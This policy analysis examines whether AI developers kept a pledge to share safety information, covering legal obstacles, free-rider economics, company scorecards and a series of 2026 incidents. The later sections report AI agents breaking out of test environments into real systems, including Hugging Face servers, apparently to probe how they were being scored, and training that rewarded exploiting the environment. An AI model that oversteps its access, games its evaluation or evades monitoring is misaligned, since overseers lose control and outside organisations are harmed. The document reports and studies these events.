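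Companies that volunteer information to the government have had strong protection for decades. An appeals court ruled in *Critical Mass* that such information was exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) if the company did not customarily release it to the public, according to the Department of Justice's history of the exemption. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning. Since then, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, nobody has had to show that a release would harm the company's competitive position.

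The Justice Department's current test, as Pollack, Quintero and McCall (2024), in *Exemption 4*, set it out, has two parts:

1. The company customarily keeps the information private.
2. The government promised confidentiality, openly or by implication, or at least gave no sign at the time that it would publish the information.

Unpublished red-teaming results that a developer sends to CAISI under a confidentiality agreement should pass both parts of the test. A jailbreak that the developer has already described in a public report would fail the first part. A company's information stays protected when officials summarise it, according to training slides from the Department of Justice. The exemption applies less clearly when CAISI's staff test a model themselves, because a requester could argue that the agency produced those results instead of obtaining them from the company.

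The risk of public release is small for most voluntary reports, and a written promise of confidentiality reduces it further. Companies may still fear it. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) listed the Act among companies' worries about reporting cyberattacks, although the *Critical Mass* rule was already in force.

### Classified knowledge about weapons

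Classification mainly limits what governments can tell companies, so developers have to guess which of their models' answers would most help a real attacker.

To receive classified intelligence, a company needs security clearances for its staff and usually for the facility where they handle the material. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) describes how investigators examine a candidate's finances, foreign contacts, travel and employment history, sometimes with a polygraph test. The government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers.

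Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment it exists, even if no official wrote it, though courts have rarely tested this rule against private parties. A developer therefore cannot safely ask a competitor's engineers whether its model's answers about warheads are correct. It needs government specialists, who may be able to say only that the model has a problem.

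Gekker and colleagues suggest ways around the barrier. Agencies could write unclassified summaries of the methods that foreign states use against AI laboratories. They could also use their own tools to attack a developer's defenses, then report the weaknesses they find without explaining the tools. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells this kind of testing, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The unclassified summaries would not obviously benefit the company, and they would reach engineers without security clearances.

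### Evidence for regulators and plaintiffs

Suppose a developer tells an agency in March that its new agent sometimes hides its actions from monitoring software. In May the agent damages a customer's systems. A regulator could use the March briefing to show that the company knew of the danger, and so could the customer's lawyers if they obtained it. Exemption 4 would not protect the company, because it limits public requests for records and does not stop a court from ordering the company to produce its own copy.

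Receiving a warning also carries legal risk. A company that has read a competitor's report of a jailbreak and done nothing will look worse in court than one that never heard of the jailbreak. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer that its engineers not receive such reports unless someone has time to act on them.

Reporting laws may also discourage companies from sharing information. If a company discusses a borderline event with competitors, the conversation may create a record that it knew enough to report the event to the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum expects companies to share less if doing so can trigger a reporting duty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants thought that companies without legal protection may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. Both are predictions, and neither source documents a case in which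 a company withheld a warning for this reason.

The workshop participants favoured a safe harbor, a rule that protects defined conduct from legal liability. The 2015 Act provides one for sharing cyber threat data. A similar rule for AI could stop regulators and plaintiffs from using a company's warning as evidence but let them prove the same facts from its internal records. The developer would then lose nothing by sending its March briefing, but it would still be liable for the damage in May. If the rule also protected the underlying facts, companies could escape responsibility for a known danger by reporting it.

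### Users' data

Developers can share most jailbreaks without mentioning anyone who used them. But to find an attacker who uses several companies' systems, the companies have to compare customers' account details, network addresses or prompts. Prompts are the most sensitive of these, since people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers' plans. The search may also include data from many innocent users.

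The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies. The Stored Communications Act restricts when certain online services may disclose the contents of customers' messages, with exceptions such as consent and the protection of the service's own rights or property. It is less clear how the act applies to conversations with a chatbot. Where it applies, companies may share account records with one another more freely than with the government. Companies must also keep the promises in their own privacy policies. In the European Union, an IP address can count as personal data. A company there needs a legal ground for sharing personal data, such as a legitimate interest in security, and may share no more than necessary.

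Companies reveal less data when they compare hashed prompts. A hash function always turns the same text into the same short string of characters, and nobody can practically calculate the text from the string.

The method has two weaknesses. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, so an attacker who rewords each prompt will escape detection. Hashes of short or predictable data also give little protection. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 internet addresses, so a fast computer can hash them all and find the one that matches. Adding a secret key before hashing stops outsiders from doing this, but not members who hold the key. European law will usually still treat the sender's hashed data as personal, because the sender can link it back to a user. Hashing therefore works best for long, repeated prompts, which copiers often use, and companies still need rules on who may see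 the results.

### Information hazards and tiers of access

Attackers can use a leaked jailbreak immediately, and they can learn from a leaked test result which model to use and for what. Thurnherr adds that testers often need special methods to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and that attackers could use the same methods.

Each new recipient increases the chance of a leak. For illustration, if every organisation had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 per cent among six recipients and 91 per cent among 120. Trusted intermediaries have had trouble with confidentiality before. Gal-Or and Ghose report that in 2003 the security firm NGSS cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting software flaws, accusing it of passing details to third parties who might be competitors. In another case, a hacker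 intercepted documents from CERT and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

Tiered access limits the damage by giving each group only the detail it can use. Thurnherr sorts information by whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak would advance dangerous capabilities or harm national security. She wrote for the British and American institutes, which have to decide what to send to similar bodies abroad, but companies could use the same tiers.

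| Tier | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Testing standards, definitions of an incident, software for running tests | Share with the whole network by default |
| "Gray Area" | Detailed test methods, forecasts of capabilities, test results shared after release | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers | Withhold from the network; perhaps share with particular allies |

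The same test results move down a tier once the model is on the market, so a developer can sometimes delay sharing them instead of keeping them secret. Another developer about to release a model with the same flaw needs the results earlier, but a short warning may be enough. Participants in the risk modelling workshop supported sharing general insights widely while reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Similarly, a developer could announce that attackers can defeat a common type of filter by splitting a request into parts, and give the exact wording only to companies that use the filter.

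### One company pays and the others benefit

The obstacles so far concern particular kinds of information, but self-interest can lead companies to withhold any kind. Suppose six developers each discover one jailbreak. Reporting it costs the sender $60,000 in engineers' time, legal review and possible embarrassment, and saves each of the other five $30,000 in testing. If all six send a report, each saves $150,000 from the others' reports and ends up $90,000 better off after the cost of its own.

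But a company that stays silent while the other five report keeps the full $150,000. Economists call this free-riding. Whatever the others do, a company saves $60,000 by staying silent. If all six reason this way, nobody reports anything, so nobody gains.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) found that companies may free-ride even when a report costs nothing to send. In its model, two companies each choose an amount *x* to spend on security. Each wants to minimise *P* × *L* + *x*, where *P* is the probability of a security breach and *L* is the loss from one. *P* falls when the company spends more, or when the other company shares part of what it has learned from its own spending.

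In one of the paper's examples, a breach would cost 432 units of money for company 1 and 250 for company 2. When they share, company 1 passes on a quarter of its security knowledge and company 2 passes on half. Each company's breach probability is 0.5 ÷ (0.5*z* + 1)², where *z* is its own spending plus what it receives from the other company. Working through the formula gives these total costs, which include spending and expected losses.

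| Who shares | Cost to company 1 | Cost to company 2 | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.0 | 13.0 | 29.0 |
| Both | 12.9 | 11.3 | 24.1 |
| Only company 2 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 25.0 |
| Only company 1 | 16.0 | 10.5 | 26.5 |

Both companies do better when both share than when neither does. Yet if company 2 shares, company 1 can cut its own cost from 12.9 to 12.0 by withholding its own information. Company 2 then spends 8 units on its own security instead of 6.3, and half of what it learns still goes to company 1. Company 2 has the same incentive to withhold. Once one stops sharing, the other gains nothing by continuing, so even a small cost of preparing reports would end the exchange. Gordon and colleagues conclude that a voluntary exchange will fail without further incentives. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified nobody after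 a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified an industry sharing center.

Their proposed remedy is to charge each member for its partner's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. A company that withheld information would then bear the losses its silence caused its partner. This would be hard to apply to AI, because the losses often fall on people outside the exchange. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. If a jailbreak helps a criminal poison strangers, the loss might not appear in either developer's accounts.

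The comparison with cybersecurity is still useful, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) observes that incentives in the two fields can have a similar structure. The comparison also suggests caution about forced sharing. Gordon and colleagues show that companies that receive help may cut their own security budgets so much that breaches become slightly more likely, even though total costs fall. An AI developer that received its competitors' tests might likewise shrink its own red team.

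### When sharing pays anyway

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. In their model, companies lose sales when shared information leaks, but gain sales when buyers trust products more because the makers cooperate on security. If the gain in trust is large enough, each company voluntarily shares some information, and when one shares more, the other does too. A company that commits to sharing first can lead a competitor to join.

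In this model, larger companies have more reason to share because the benefit applies to more sales. Close competitors also have more reason to share, partly because better security lets them avoid cutting prices, an effect antitrust officials would not welcome. Companies still share less than would be best for society, or even for their combined profits.

Developers have less incentive to share when sharing reduces a competitor's cost on every sale. For example, a developer that gives away a cheaper-to-run filter helps a competitor undercut its prices. A warning about a jailbreak doesn't reduce the competitor's cost per sale, so it should be easier to obtain.

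Whether frontier developers are closer to the pessimistic model or the hopeful one depends largely on their customers. A bank choosing an AI supplier may care whether the supplier learns from other companies' incidents. But buyers cannot favor suppliers that exchange this information unless they know which ones do. If the Forum published how many reports each member sends, members would have a commercial reason to send more.

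Companies also have more reason to share when the exchange is repeated. In the example with six developers, a company that stays silent saves $60,000 once, but loses $90,000 in every later round if the others respond by cutting it off. Sharing then pays for any company that expects the exchange to last and cares enough about the later rounds.

This works only if the others notice the silence, and a company with nothing to report looks the same as one that is hiding something. Gekker and colleagues propose that a sharing body require its members to contribute, and that members' benefits could depend on reporting incidents. A body could also require members to run an agreed set of tests on each new model and share the results, good or bad, so that a company that stayed silent would visibly be breaking the rules.

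## Have the companies kept the pledge?

All sixteen signatories have joined a body that works on shared safety standards, so each has met the pledge's only firm duty. It is much harder to judge whether they have pursued the broader aim of telling one another and governments about dangers, because most of that exchange is confidential. Researchers have scored the companies on what they disclose about this exchange. Recorded dates from a series of incidents in 2026, in which AI models broke into real computer systems, also show how quickly the news spread.

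### How the signatories scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored every signatory one or zero on each. They used only information that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so a company could raise its score by publishing more. Four of the indicators concern the information-sharing pledge.

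| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | Non-public information about risks, capabilities or attacks on safeguards, shared mainly for safety and outside commercial partnerships | 9 of 16 |
| Shares information with government | Non-public information on the same subjects, passed on through a lasting and proactive arrangement | 2 of 16 |
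| Belongs to a forum | Membership of a body that develops standards and best practices for frontier AI safety | 16 of 16 |
| Forum passes on information about risks | Sensitive information, with limits on who may join and how members may use it | 7 of 16 |

The team applied the test for government sharing strictly. Stability AI received no point for taking part in a US Senate forum on AI, because it had not initiated the contact and the contact did not continue. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, because of their 2024 testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

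OpenAI and Anthropic scored 100 per cent across the four indicators. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft scored 75 per cent, and IBM, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI scored 50 per cent. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia and Palantir scored 25 per cent, earning only the point for belonging to a forum.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 75 per cent on this pledge, compared with 37.5 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap across all eight commitments, and suggest that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's business practices. For this pledge, membership of the Frontier Model Forum explains the gap more directly. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Forum, and the seventh, Inflection, scored below the later group's average. Forum members averaged 83 per cent, compared with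 35 per cent for all other signatories.

The pledge ranks fourth among the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reports | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI against society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
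| Protecting model weights | 23% |

Some of these averages overstate what the companies have done. A developer that makes no sound or images received full credit for marking them, and every signatory received the point for belonging to a forum. Without that point, the average for information sharing would fall from 53 to 37.5 per cent, close to the score for red-teaming. The figure for model weights is also uncertain. The study's abstract gives 17 per cent, and the difference comes from Palantir, which has full credit in the tables of scores but zero in the text.

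### Credit for membership

A Forum member could score 75 per cent on this pledge through its memberships alone. Amazon, for example, received the point for sharing with other companies because it belonged to the Forum, which "facilitates information-sharing among companies". It received another because the Forum shares information on risks, and a third for joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run group that all sixteen signatories had joined. The team could award all three points without finding any particular warning Amazon had sent or received.

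This is a serious weakness because the study's evidence ends three months before the Forum announced the 2025 agreement. The Forum's members therefore earned these points before they had a formal agreement to exchange confidential findings.

The scores can also be too low. If an engineer at Cohere had privately warned a rival about a jailbreak every week, Cohere would have received no credit unless it published that fact. Wang and colleagues note that a company may not be free to disclose on its own what it has shared with others. A low score therefore shows a lack of published evidence but doesn't prove that a company shared nothing.

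If the researchers also counted the later testing agreements that Google DeepMind and Microsoft made with CAISI, Google's and Microsoft's scores would rise to 100 per cent, and the average score for the pledge would rise to 56 per cent. Four of the sixteen signatories would then have the point for sharing information with government.

An earlier, less formal review reached a similar result. According to Wang and colleagues, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, reporting for MIT Technology Review in 2024, asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of progress on information sharing.

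### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026, but covers only four signatories. The institute asked seven experts to grade nine developers and averaged the grades. For information sharing and public messaging, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. The five developers that had not signed the commitments each received a D or lower.

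These grades are weak evidence of whether the companies kept the pledge. Only one of the ten indicators behind them, on reporting serious incidents and notifying governments, closely matches it. The others include whether a developer publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it signed the European Union's Code of Practice, and whether it answered the institute's survey.

On sharing between companies, the institute gave its panel the same paragraph about the Forum for all four signatories. The institute noted that the Forum had not disclosed which firms had shared information or about what types of incident. The difference between Anthropic's B+ and Meta's D+ therefore cannot reflect any evidence about what each company tells its competitors.

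The entries on governments are more informative:

- Anthropic has procedures for reporting serious incidents as California and the European Union require.
- Google "aim[s] to share" information with authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.
- Meta plans to give authorities summaries of its risk assessments for models in internal use, "as appropriate".
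- OpenAI has no written requirement to notify any external body, according to its own answer to the survey.

OpenAI's answer is compatible with its perfect score in the 2025 study, because a company can give an agency access to its models under an agreement and still have no internal rule on whom staff should call when something goes wrong. The institute warns that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

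### The dates of the 2026 incidents

In 2026, models from four signatories broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Another case involved an OpenAI agent and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The ability to break into real systems is a dangerous capability, so the signatories' promise to work toward sharing information covers events like these.

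| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September, to the Australian government | 10 September | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's own notice unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
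| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | Unknown; late July at the latest | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google model, three companies | May | Unknown; late July at the latest | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report |
| Meta model, one outside service | May | Unknown; late July at the latest | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August, after a press report |

The Australian government heard about the Medicare case 84 days after it happened. OpenAI may have taken twelve weeks to notice its agent's activity, or it may have noticed quickly and waited to tell anyone. Only the second would be a failure to share information, but the date OpenAI noticed is missing, so it is unclear which happened.

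OpenAI messaged Hugging Face nine days after the attack began, and said publicly a day later that its models were responsible. The public learned of Anthropic's first breach three to four months after it happened. The delay was two to three months for Meta and about four months for Google.

These delays alone do not show a breach of the pledge, because it concerns sharing with companies and governments, and a separate commitment covers public reports. Google might have told the affected companies, the Forum and CAISI in July and still said nothing in public until September. The columns for private notice would settle this, but they are mostly empty. The dates, like the scores, therefore cannot establish how much was shared privately, though they do show some of the routes by which the news travelled.

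### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know at the time who was responsible.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own account of the next few days, which shows that the company knew little about what had happened. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. On 19 July, it identified an attack on its own systems and began revoking stolen credentials. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked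 them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face, one day more than these dates imply.

OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents, but once it did, it told the victim, Hugging Face, at once and the public a day later. If the two companies had compared technical traces of the attack on 16 July, they might have made the connection four days earlier. But Hugging Face does not belong to the Forum, so the 2025 agreement gave them no ready-made way to do that.

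More detailed information took longer to appear. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding an explanation of how the attack had happened. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report "for everyone". Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, and OpenAI issued a short update two days later. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

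Companies have a reason to wait before publicly reporting an incident, because mistakes in the report can unfairly harm a company it names. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face had to correct its reconstruction, including the length of the attack and, on 30 July, the role of outside parties. Such mistakes matter less in a confidential warning, where the sender can mark what is uncertain and correct it the next day.

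### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after it named its models. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that it was working with both on an outside assessment of how the models had behaved.

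The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their actions seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scoring them.

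OpenAI's most important admission for the pledge is that it saw warning signs in the weeks before the attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet from their closed test environment in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

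These reports let competitors check whether their own training rewarded the same behaviour, and whether their own alerts reached someone with the power to stop a test. The outside assessments made the account more credible than a company's word alone. But the May warning became public three months after OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem, and it is not known whether other developers heard of it privately before then.

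### Four developers and one testing partner

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all hired Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking abilities. In a typical test, Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe environment and asks it to attack a target. In these tests, the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* explains that OpenAI's model, for example, broke into a real website with the same name as its fictional target. This was separate from the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own tests.

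*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular warned the developers concerned in late July. Anthropic published its cases on 30 July. OpenAI and Meta had confirmed theirs by 7 August, and Google followed in September, about seven weeks after the warning.

On 7 August Irregular called the three cases then known "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company refused to say whether the problem had affected other clients. If Irregular told all four developers in July, as it later said, it already knew about Google's case by then. A contractor may owe its clients confidentiality, so the refusal is understandable, but it left developers outside the group with incomplete information about the problem.

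Constantin argues that the shared cause makes the incidents mainly a problem of managing suppliers. If four developers had independently lost control of their models, the main concern would be what the models could do. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepts that his company erred but says the models made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Both can be right, and each account suggests a different warning. Irregular's other clients needed to know about the internet connection, while every developer could benefit from knowing that a model might attack a real company after mistaking it for part of an exercise.

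### Could earlier sharing have prevented repeats?

Anthropic's breaches began in April, and the Google and Meta cases followed in May. Because the cause was the same, a single message to Irregular after the first breach could have protected its other clients, without a general warning to all developers.

Anthropic and Irregular could have warned others about the breach only if they had noticed it, and there is no public evidence that either knew in April that a model had reached a real system. If neither knew, no sharing agreement would have helped, and the failure was in how they monitored the tests. If one of them did know, a warning might have protected the companies that Google's and Meta's models broke into a month later.

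OpenAI's discovery in late May came too late to stop most of these breaches. But if OpenAI had told the other developers that its models were getting out of a closed test environment, they would have had a reason to search their own test records. They might then have found their breaches and warned the affected organisations up to two months before Irregular contacted them.

Sharing with competitors mattered less in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI already had the warnings it needed. Its staff had seen the problem, but the evaluation continued. A report from another developer in June might have persuaded OpenAI to take its own alert more seriously, though that is speculation. OpenAI's own teams first needed to tell one another about the problem and act on it.

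### Did the Forum's channel carry any of this?

The Frontier Model Forum's progress update of February 2026 came before all five cases in the table, so it cannot show whether members used the channel for them.

The 2025 agreement would have allowed members to discuss most of what they learned. A model that breaks into real companies clearly has a capability of concern, which the agreement covers. The faulty test environment fits less obviously, because it was a flaw in a contractor's set-up and the agreement's category for vulnerabilities covers flaws that compromise the models themselves. The most urgent message was "check your settings with Irregular", but a cautious lawyer might have hesitated to approve a message that said only that.

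The known warning came to the developers from Irregular instead. This was efficient because the contractor could identify which of its clients the fault had affected, but it would not have reached developers that used a different contractor and had made the same mistake. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* reports that Irregular said it was preparing a paper on running such tests safely, which could help those developers.

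The executives' demands for details from OpenAI in July are weak evidence that the Forum's channel had failed. If some of the executives worked for Forum members, those companies had apparently not received a full explanation within two weeks of the attack. But the executives may all have worked for companies outside the Forum, and OpenAI was still investigating what had happened.

### What the companies say

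Anthropic said that a "misunderstanding" with Irregular had left its models connected to the internet, although they were told they had no access. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its test with Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by its testing partner and compared its case to those that other companies had already reported. Google confirmed that its model had broken into the three systems but called the breaches inadvertent.

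The shared cause makes these explanations credible, and Irregular broadly accepts them. But they only explain why the models got out, while the pledge concerns what the companies did afterwards. A contractor's mistake in May does not explain why the public learned of Google's case only in September, or why Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after journalists had found out about them. Google may have needed the time to investigate or to let the affected companies repair their systems, and Anthropic's faster publication does not prove that Google could have done the same.

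OpenAI's explanation for the Hugging Face attack is more useful because it covers how the company handled the warnings. Its technical report includes a plan to centralise and strengthen incident response and to improve monitoring and alerts. The plan fits what happened, since one part of the company had seen a problem weeks before another part recognised the attack. A central team would also give competitors and governments one place to send a warning, but the plan would still need a rule about when OpenAI warns them.

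### The narrow duty to join a forum

All sixteen signatories had met this duty by the end of 2024 through the AI Safety Institute's consortium. Meeting it took little effort, and Apple, which met only 13 per cent of all the indicators in the 2025 study, did so as easily as OpenAI. The ten signatories outside the Forum depend on the consortium, but the government has since renamed and reorganised the institute that created it. The pledge describes a forum through which companies can "develop, advance, and adopt" standards. If the consortium no longer does that work, those ten would need another forum to keep meeting the duty, although the government's decision would hardly be their fault.

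### The broad aim of sharing

The evidence on actual sharing varies much more between companies. The table combines the 2025 scores with later developments.

| Signatories | Sharing with companies | Sharing with governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes, according to the Forum; they also tested each other's models | Testing agreements since 2024 |
| Google, Microsoft | Yes, according to the Forum | Later testing agreements with CAISI |
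| Amazon, Meta | Yes, according to the Forum | Little public evidence |
| IBM, Salesforce, Scale AI | Some evidence by the end of 2024 | Scale AI developed a test with CAISI; little evidence for the others |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Stability AI | Little or none by the end of 2024 | Little or none by the end of 2024 |

The companies in the last row have not necessarily broken the pledge. Several of them do not mainly develop frontier models and may have few dangerous capabilities to report. Wang and colleagues criticise the commitments for applying the same requirements to companies with very different businesses. Stability AI received a point for commitments on sharing information about child sexual abuse material, which falls under trust and safety risks. Nvidia has since helped to draft the SAFE proposal, a step toward sharing that has not yet led to any exchange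 of information. The lack of evidence is more troubling for companies such as Cohere, which develops its own general-purpose models.

On the available evidence, the six Forum members have kept the pledge as written. They have worked toward sharing, in the ordinary sense of the words, by negotiating an agreement that the Forum says they have used. The evidence is stronger for Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI than for Amazon and Meta because those four also have agreements with the government.

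The pledge may not have caused any of this, since developers had other reasons to act, including pressure from the Trump administration and revenue lost to adversarial distillation.

The incidents of 2026 are also evidence against the claim that the companies share information promptly when something goes wrong. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI did not share its early warning outside the company, and the Australian government waited twelve weeks for news about its own portal. In the other four cases, the first known warning came from a victim or a contractor. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and Irregular told its clients about the faulty tests.
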